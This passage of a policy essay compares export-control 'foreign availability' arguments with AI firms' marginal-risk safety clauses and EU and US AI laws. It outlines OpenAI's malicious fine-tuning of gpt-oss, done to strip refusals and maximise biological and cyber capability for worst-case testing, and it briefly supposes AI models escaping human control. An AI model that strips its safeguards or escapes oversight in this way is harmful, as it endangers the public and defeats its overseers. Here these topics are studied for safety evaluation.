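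This protection for exporters covers much less than it seems to. It applies only to controls imposed for national security, and it excludes encryption products that the government moved off its munitions list in 1996. Its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have been NATO members since 2004.

The legal basis is also old. After the Export Administration Act lapsed, the government kept the export regulations in force under emergency powers (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Congress repealed most of the act in 2018. Under the current U.S. Code, unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective". For most exporters, foreign availability is now probably more useful as an argument than as a legal right.

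### Encryption that the government could break

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. An attacker without the key can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. There are therefore 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys.

Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but the government treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. Before 1996, the munitions list covered products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

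Keys at the 40-bit limit soon proved easy to break. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke one in three and a half hours using about 250 university computers. At that speed a 56-bit key would have taken him about 26 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. That machine could have done the equivalent search for a 40-bit key in about three seconds.

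The government raised the limit in stages:

| Date | What most companies could export without a separate license for each sale |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Keys of up to 40 bits |
| End of 1996 | Keys of up to 56 bits for two years, if the company planned to add key recovery |
| End of 1998 | Keys of up to 56 bits, with no key recovery plan |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length for most non-government customers, after a government review of the product |

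*Key recovery* means keeping a spare key that the police can obtain with legal authority. From the end of 1996, companies could export products with keys of any length if the products had key recovery. The government was in effect offering to relax the export limit in exchange for another way to read encrypted messages. Few customers wanted a product with a spare key that the American police could obtain.

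### Counting the foreign products

Opponents of the controls needed to show that foreigners could already buy strong encryption elsewhere. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) made the best-known attempt in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They posted requests for information on internet newsgroups and mailing lists, and searched trade magazines and the web. They found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. Of these, 139 came from Britain and 104 from Germany.

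At least 167 of the products used algorithms stronger than DES, the 56-bit American standard. The survey also found 512 foreign companies, in at least 67 countries, that made or distributed encryption products. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be, on average, about as good as American ones.

The survey is good evidence that strong encryption was available from non-US sources. Quantity was hardly a problem, because a company can copy software at almost no cost. But the researchers counted products, not users, so the survey does not show how many people would switch to foreign products. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, partly funded the study. This is no reason to doubt the counts, because anyone could check them against the published list of products, but the judgment about quality deserves more caution.

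A bill called the PROTECT Act would have made foreign availability a legal ground for exporting strong encryption. One supporter told a U.S. Senate hearing that it allowed the "immediate exportability of strong encryption products" whenever foreign products were equally strong. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee but went no further. Without a new law, companies had no formal way to argue from foreign availability, because the procedure for doing so excluded the encryption products they most wanted to sell.

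### The security agencies' reply

*Encryption Policy and Market Trends* describes encryption policy as a conflict between code making, which protects companies from spies and people from snooping, and code breaking, which lets governments read what criminals and foreign armies write. FBI director Louis Freeh repeatedly told Congress that unbreakable encryption would make wiretaps useless. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was at least as worried.

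The agencies could admit that foreign encryption products existed and still defend export controls. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or operating system, and American companies made most of those. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarize, found that American software still dominated world markets and that foreign products might be less secure than advertised. Every country that was a major producer of commercial encryption also had some export controls.

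So *q* could be low even though a determined person could easily find a substitute. Suppose that 30 of 100 foreign targets switch to a product the NSA cannot read, while the other 70 keep their weak American software. The control then preserves useful access to those 70, but the 30 who switched probably include the most careful spies and traffickers, whose messages the agency most wanted to read.

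The same 1996 study acknowledged that American companies may have left better security out of general-purpose software because they could not export it. That year, a National Research Council committee concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually but not abolishing them, and allowing exports of 56-bit DES immediately.

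### The relaxation of 2000

The Clinton administration announced in September 1999 that it would largely give up limiting key length, and the new rules took effect on January 14, 2000. The controls then depended much less on how strong a product was and more on who was buying it. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies still had to submit products for review before selling them and report some exports afterwards, and the government could still examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and countries of concern.

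George Washington University's Cyberspace Policy Institute had produced the 1999 survey. CSPRI's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, a later note from the university, says the survey arguably led to changes in the controls. The survey appeared three months before the announcement, so it may have helped. But software companies had been lobbying for years, and hobbyists had broken the 56-bit standard. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel also ruled that the licensing rules for encryption source code violated freedom of speech, although the full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.

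The export rules already looked silly because the government controlled encryption code on a disk but not the same code in a printed book. Supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, printed its source code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages back into a computer. AI companies that publish model weights benefit from a similar exemption for published technology, without having to print and scan them.

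### What the encryption controls gained and cost

The controls probably gave the intelligence agencies several more years of access to foreigners who used ordinary American software. Nobody outside those agencies can tell how much useful information they collected, or how much of it they would have obtained anyway.

The commercial costs are easier to see, although companies probably exaggerated them. The usual example was Brokat, a German firm that got into internet banking because it could offer stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. A government advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues said Brokat had 50% of the European internet banking market and warned that America could lose its lead in electronic commerce. But Brokat became insolvent in 2001, and American companies went on to dominate electronic commerce in much of the world.

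The security cost lasted longer. Web servers in the 1990s had to communicate with both American and export browsers, so engineers built weak "export-grade" options into the software that protects web connections. After 2000 hardly anyone needed these options, but many servers still supported them. In March 2015 researchers revealed an attack called FREAK that exploited them:

1. A browser asks a website for a normal, strong connection.
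2. An attacker on the same network changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
3. The server replies with a weak 512-bit key, and a bug in the browser makes it accept the key.
4. The attacker breaks the key, which took several hours and about $100 of rented computing power, and can then read or alter the traffic.

A 512-bit key of this type is weak, because such keys need far more bits than the ones in the table. Many servers kept using the same weak key for a long time, so an attacker who broke it once could attack many visitors. When the researchers announced the flaw, more than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable, including the NSA's. Two months later another team published Logjam, an attack that exploited a different export-grade option and affected about 8% of the million most popular websites.

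There is little public evidence that criminals used either attack, so the damage may have been small. But the weak keys had spread to American websites, which the controls were never meant to affect, and remained in use fifteen years after the main reason for them had gone.

In January 2025, the export control list still covered encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, or longer than 512 bits for the type of key that FREAK attacked. The government had relaxed the controls by adding exceptions and had barely changed the old thresholds.

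### Computers that outgrew their limits

The government repeatedly raised the speed above which exporting a computer required an individual license. From January 1996, exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia without one. The limit was 85,000 by January 2001 and 190,000 by early 2002, a 27-fold rise in six years. Without these increases, exporters would soon have needed licenses for ordinary office equipment. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer by showing it surrounded by tanks, because export rules treated it as a supercomputer for some destinations.

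In 2006 the government adopted a new unit, the weighted teraflop, which is a trillion operations per second adjusted for the type of processor. By January 2025 the rules covered technology for developing or producing computers above 24 weighted teraflops, and withheld one license exception from technology for computers above 70. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, which applied to finished computers.

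Raising a threshold lets regulators focus on machines that are still hard to get. But designing a weapon does not take more computing power just because shops sell faster computers. American scientists designed hydrogen bombs in the 1950s on machines far slower than the ones that needed no license in 1996. So each time regulators raised the threshold, they conceded that the control no longer prevented some dangerous uses. Denying a country one fast computer also became less effective as engineers learned to link many ordinary ones together.

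In 2023 the bureau changed the technical limits it had set for advanced chips a year earlier and extended the controls to more countries, so these thresholds have not simply risen as those for computers did. The United States and its allies controlled much of the supply of such chips, so foreign availability was a weaker objection to the controls than it had been for desktop computers.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

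The government applied similar reasoning to AI models in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on January 15. It limited exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, put the weights of some AI models on the export control list.

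The control covered closed models whose training took at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. The rule includes a way to estimate this number for a simple model:

training operations = 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data

For example, Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion word fragments. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold. The bureau knew of no open-weight model above the threshold when it issued the rule.

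A company needed a license to send controlled weights anywhere abroad. The bureau would normally approve applications for 18 allied countries and territories and refuse the rest, with an exception for companies based in those 18 places that stored the weights securely. Foreigners could still use the models over the internet, the kind of access the government cut off in its June 2026 order against Anthropic.

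The bureau's explanation for not controlling less capable models closely follows the standard foreign availability argument. Their weights were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them "would be ineffective". The bureau reached this conclusion even though it admitted that these models had already "shown concerning capabilities".

The bureau did not control published weights because it judged that "for now" their benefits outweighed their risks. The best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, and small companies and safety researchers depended on them. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that the rule did not inhibit anyone from publishing weights. Oddly, this meant a company needed a license to send its weights to one customer in Brazil but not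 to post them online for anyone to download.

### A threshold that could only rise

The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker closed model when a better one was free to download. To apply this, it needed to turn "less powerful" into a number of training operations:

1. Identify the most capable model with published weights, using a combination of common benchmarks.
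2. Work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
3. Exempt closed models trained with fewer operations than that.

The number could never fall, even if someone published a more efficient training method. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes it as a scale that could "float upwards" as companies released better open models.

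Suppose a company publishes a model that would take 2 × 10²⁶ operations to match with the best published methods. The threshold then rises from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶:

| Closed model | Training operations | Before the open release | After the open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | Free to export | Free to export |
| B | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | License needed | Free to export |
| C | 4 × 10²⁶ | License needed | License needed |

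If researchers later find a way to match the open model with only 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold stays at 2 × 10²⁶ and model B stays free of controls.

Any developer, including Meta, a Chinese company or a university, could raise the threshold by publishing a sufficiently capable model. Ordinary foreign availability, by contrast, only counts products from outside the United States. An American company could even have freed one of its own closed models from the controls by publishing another that was just as good, although it would have given away a valuable product.

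The government kept some control over how models' capabilities were measured. An exporter could rely on the bureau's guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. If neither existed, it could ask the bureau to classify its model. In practice, a new open model might not have freed other models from export controls until officials had agreed on how capable the open model was.

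The threshold counted computing power instead of measuring the closed model itself, so a hostile government that pushed it up by giving away an open model could free closed models that were more capable. If the rule had compared capability directly, the government would probably have gained little, since it would have had to give away a model as capable as the ones it wanted to free. The bureau acknowledged that closed developers had secret methods that produced more capability from the same computing power. If such a method were twice as efficient as the published ones, a closed model trained with 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations would perform like one trained with 3.8 × 10²⁶ by published methods. It would be well ahead of the open model in the example but still exempt. This gap would grow as methods improved, because the threshold could not fall. Testing the closed models directly would have been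 more accurate, but companies would have found it harder to know in advance whether they needed a license.

The floating threshold was also vulnerable to baseline creep. If someone published a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, the rule would lift controls on closed models that were no more capable. That makes sense if only the danger added by each export matters, but the formula didn't require officials to consider whether the open model had made the world much more dangerous. The bureau separately promised to monitor the risks of open models and consider responses if they grew.

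The best argument for the rule was that even a temporary delay in the spread of advanced weights would be useful. The bureau wanted them to spread in stages, so that people could study the risks of each generation and develop protections before it spread around the world. The length of the delay would have depended on how quickly open-weight models caught up with closed ones.

The bureau never enforced the rule. Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The announcement did not formally repeal the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from May 2026, found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations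 and that the department had told its staff not to enforce it. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) also reported no formal repeal.

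## AI companies' safety rules and the comparison with rivals' models

The AI Diffusion Rule would have freed some closed models from export controls whenever someone published a better open one. At about the same time, several AI companies were writing similar comparisons into their own rules, called *safety frameworks*. These began as voluntary documents in which a developer lists the capabilities it considers most dangerous and the protections that models with those capabilities need. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, counts thirteen organizations with a framework. At least six of the thirteen consider marginal risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication.

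### Origins of the marginal-risk test

Engineers compared new risks with existing ones long before AI. European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that requires a new system to be "globally at least as good" as what already exists. When a new railway signalling system replaces an old one, meeting this requirement keeps the total risk from rising. But a new AI model is usually added to the older ones instead of replacing them, so the total risk can rise even if the new model is no worse than the others.

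In AI, the test became prominent in early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues proposed their six-step method during a dispute over open-weight models. The US government took up the idea that July in a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that had to advise the president on open-weight models. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* examined the risks and benefits that open weights add beyond those of closed models and other technology. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

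In 2024, people mostly used the test to ask whether a model added anything to a search engine or a textbook. Now the comparison is often with another AI model, which may be dangerous itself. Models have also become much more capable. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Sixteen months later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. When the existing tools were fairly harmless, a small marginal risk meant that the total risk from AI was probably small too, but now the total could be large even when the marginal risk is small.

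### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It applies only to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with *High* capability significantly increases an existing danger of this kind, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with *Critical* capability could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

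OpenAI added a section on marginal risk in April 2025. It applies when another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that capability, but only if it meets all these conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
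3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". This is a fair account of what the clause might lead to, though the clause only lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards, not abandon them.

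OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is a weak limit. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could drop to 50% and still keep that promise. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

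Rivals' models can influence OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. When the safety group assesses whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI does not have to announce when this affects its decision.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and European law. Under this framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model without further protections if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and there is no exception for rivals' behavior. The older framework still applies, and OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach. The newer one may limit the company's use of the marginal-risk clause, although OpenAI has much discretion over what counts as acceptable.

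### Anthropic's promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company broadened this exception. If a rival passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic could lower its own protections on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

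Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to start with promises of strong future protections, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker promises and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also dropped the implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable, but it did not remove any protections already in place.

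Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, which took effect in July, as current on December 2. Under this version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do. Some more demanding measures, such as protecting weights against theft by the most capable governments, are only recommendations for the whole industry. Three further promises depend on competitors:

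| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

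The table leaves out the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a competitor with weak protections is close behind. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, though it would "strongly consider" doing so. If it decides that the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because its share of that risk is small, it must publish its reasoning, including how its models and protections compare with competitors', what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument about its small share plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report.

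These promises may soon matter. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. On November 10, 2026, the company stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, but was uncertain. If Anthropic builds a model that does, how far it must delay will depend partly on what its competitors have built and how well they protect it.

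### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Williams and colleagues quote the frameworks these four companies published in 2025:

| Company | Version | How it uses the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without that particular model |
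| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might adopt its protections only if others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but still said its security recommendations had little social value unless the whole field applied them. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the September version on a page that the company updated in April 2026, so some details may have changed.

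Meta's test is the most permissive if taken literally. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day. Each could argue that a catastrophe would have been possible without its model, so neither model would be critical. Williams and colleagues compare this with a miner who develops mesothelioma after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner can argue that the miner would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. How Meta applies its test in practice is unclear.

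Amazon's wording may be much stricter if its "existing tools" exclude rivals' chatbots, because a model can easily be more helpful than a search engine without being more helpful than every other model on the market.

### Fixed and moving baselines

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two ways to choose a baseline. A company can measure risk against what was available on a fixed date, or against what is available when it releases a model.

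OpenAI and Anthropic use both a fixed baseline and a comparison with rivals. OpenAI rates a model High for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A 2026 model that only matches a 2025 model rated High is therefore also High. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for novel weapons. Both companies consider rivals later, when deciding what to do about a dangerous model. Meta considers existing tools earlier, when deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need special treatment, so as those tools improve, Meta could end up never considering safeguards for the model.

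A moving baseline allows baseline creep, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose that the risk of some catastrophe starts at an index of 100, and that each new model may add up to 10% to the risk already present:

| After release | Highest risk allowed, moving baseline | Highest risk allowed, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 110 |
| 3 | 133 | 110 |
| 4 | 146 | 110 |
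| 5 | 161 | 110 |

The risk has risen by 61% even though every developer has obeyed the rule. Five companies making one release each could do this in a few months. To keep the total at 110 after five releases, the moving rule would have to limit each increase to about 1.9%, and it is hard to imagine a test precise enough to measure that. The example assumes that every release uses its full allowance and that defenses do not improve, so 61% is the most the rule permits over five releases rather than a prediction.

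A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. If careless developers have already pushed the index to 146, a company that promised to stay at 110 might have to withhold a model that adds nothing to the danger. The Forum warns that fixed standards could hold back careful developers in this way, and that the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI. A comparison with 2021 can show how much more dangerous the world has become, but not how much safer it would be without one particular model.

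The Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards for comparison. That would discourage a company from falling behind the others, but the promise would require less if standards slipped across the industry.

### GovAI's objections

Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline for weakening safeguards. To do this safely, a company has to establish that the competitor's model is dangerous enough, that its protections are weaker, and that matching those weaker protections would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

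It is hard for a company to assess a rival's models and safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not say for certain whether its own model had crossed a capability threshold, and it would know much less about a competitor's. Competitors may keep some protections secret, and different methods can work equally well. Companies sometimes test each other's models, which helps. But a company that wants to cut costs has a reason to see its rivals' safeguards as worse than they are.

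Even a company with perfect information can increase misuse by copying a rival's weak safeguards. Some would-be attackers may not know about the rival's model, or may find it hard to run. Suppose a popular model's safeguards stop 100 would-be attackers, of whom 60 switch to an equally capable rival and 40 give up. In the formula 1 − *qe*, *q* is then 0.6 and *e* is 1, so the safeguards prevent 40% of the harm, which would return if the company removed them. The formula leaves out attackers who could do more by combining two models than by using either one.

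The argument for copying a rival is weaker still for accidents, because these increase with the number of users. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 20 million users and gives dangerously bad health advice to one in a million of them, harming 20 people. If a company with 500 million users removes safeguards that had prevented nearly all such cases, and its rate rises to match the rival's, it harms about 500 more people. Williams and colleagues note that two models, each with a 1% chance of escaping human control, could double the probability of an escape compared with one, and that escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

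They also point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. The comparison works well for accidents, since the airline's own passengers would bear the extra risk. It works less well for misuse, because an attacker, unlike a passenger, may look for the weakest safeguards on the market.

The brief warns that standards could fall in two ways. One careless company could set off a rapid race to the bottom, or many small concessions could add up unnoticed (baseline creep). The brief recommends only that companies and regulators not accept comparison with competitors as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion. It leaves detailed proposals for later.

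### The case against restraint by one company

Anthropic defends its 2026 policy by arguing that one company cannot control the total risk. It says that if it paused development to build better protections while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Restraint could increase harm if it drives ordinary users to a less safe product. Suppose one model causes one serious accident per million users and a rival causes three. If the first model becomes slow or unhelpful and 100 million people switch to the rival, accidents among them rise from 100 to 300. This is Huber's argument again, with the careful company's model as the safer product.

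A promise to pause can also make a company less honest. Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because under the old policy doing so would have triggered very expensive protections or a pause. Williams and Freund were initially critical of the change but came to prefer a company that openly explains why it is going ahead to one that retains a promise it will not honor. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the same transparency. A published report also doesn't give governments the credible warning that a real pause would have.

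The defense is a better reason to keep developing AI than to remove existing safeguards. A company that stops releasing new models may lose many of its customers. Keeping a filter usually does much less harm to its business, since filters like Fable 5's interrupt only a small share of sessions. Strict safeguards do not always put a company at a disadvantage, because a reputation for safety can also attract customers.

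### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Because nobody can recall open weights, the company tried to find out beforehand how dangerous an attacker could make them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They call the method *malicious fine-tuning*, meaning that they deliberately trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it:

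1. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests.
2. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, rewarding good answers.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code in "capture the flag" contests, in which a hacker breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other developers, including DeepSeek.

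Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but on most of the biology tests, other open models came close to it without malicious training. OpenAI concluded that the release would not substantially advance what open models could do. Since gpt-oss had not reached High, the company did not need its marginal-risk clause.

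OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss is fairly persuasive because it measured more than marginal risk. It compared the model with open rivals and with a threshold tied to the tools of 2021, which does not rise when rivals release something dangerous. OpenAI also trained the model maliciously for the test, using better methods than most attackers would have had. The comparison with rivals probably overstated the risk gpt-oss added, since an attacker could train those models maliciously too.

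If OpenAI had found only that gpt-oss was slightly ahead of its rivals, that would have shown little about the total danger, because the rivals might already have been dangerous. Once released, gpt-oss also became part of the baseline for the next open release. The tests measured only what people could get the model to do at the time. OpenAI's framework treats any such result as a lower limit on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use it, and the weights will still be available when they do. A high score on biology questions also does not guarantee success in a laboratory.

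Comparing test scores also leaves out how easy each model is to run. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single high-end chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek's R1 had 671 billion weights and normally needed a server with several such chips. An attacker who could not afford to run R1 might therefore have gained much more from gpt-oss-120b than the small difference in scores suggests.

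## How AI laws treat models already released

A company cannot rewrite a law the way Anthropic rewrote its own safety framework in February 2026. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the US government runs a voluntary review. Most of these rules are strictest for new models. They differ in what they require for older ones and in whether a developer can defend itself by arguing that the same capability is available elsewhere.

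| Rule | Models covered | Models released earlier | Availability elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers must comply by August 2, 2027 | Can excuse weaker protection of a model's weights |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | No transparency report unless the developer substantially modifies the model | Counts only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model |
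| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | As in California, plus a filing to keep operating them | As in California |
| US voluntary review | Closed "state-of-the-art" models | No review | Unknown, because the test is secret |

### Europe's later deadline for old models

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to do large-scale harm to public health, safety or security. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model belongs in this group if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that a model above this threshold is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can add models below it.

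Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. A developer that put a model on the EU market before the duties began has until August 2, 2027, to comply. This is a two-year delay, not a permanent exemption. The EU also set deadlines for old chemicals, but it gave some chemical companies eleven years.

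The existing stock of models is also far smaller than the roughly 100,000 old chemicals European regulators had to deal with. The research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

Some old models cannot fully comply with the EU AI Act because their developers no longer have complete records of the training data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that developers need not retrain an old model, or make it unlearn material, if this is not feasible. They must disclose and justify what is missing. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* describes the same concession. The concession resembles the retrofitting argument for old power plants but is easier to defend, because it excuses only the impractical step.

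Developers will probably have retired many of the old closed models by the August 2027 deadline. The deadline is less effective for open-weight models. For example, Meta can publish missing documents about Llama 3.1, but it cannot add a safeguard to copies people downloaded in 2024.

People can also keep building on those copies. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that the later deadline also covers modified versions if both the original and the modified version were on the market before August 2025. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model after that takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Llama 3.1 was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. Someone could therefore use more than 10²⁵ operations to modify it, enough to bring a new model under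 the strictest rules, without taking on a developer's duties.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package published on July 24, 2026, that took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* keeps the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models.

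The package did enlarge another exemption. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. A system already on the market when those rules begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), lawmakers postponed the start of the rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. They also moved the exemption's cut-off from August 2, 2026, to the new start dates.

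Companies thus gained 16 to 24 months to launch systems that may never have to comply. American gun makers had much less time before the 1994 assault weapons ban, yet they more than doubled their production of those weapons that year.

Lawmakers were stricter about AI-generated images, video, audio and text. Companies whose systems were producing these before August 2, 2026, had until December 2 to start marking the output as artificial.

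### Safe reference models

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's code of practice, which is voluntary. Under the code's safety chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The main conditions are:

1. The reference model was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has passed a full risk assessment.
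2. The signatory knows the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards well.
3. Nobody has reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.
4. The new model scores no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences, and raises no materially different danger.

The signatory then does not have to hire outside evaluators before release or give outside researchers free access afterwards. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus, the most capable of the three, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it has little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku.

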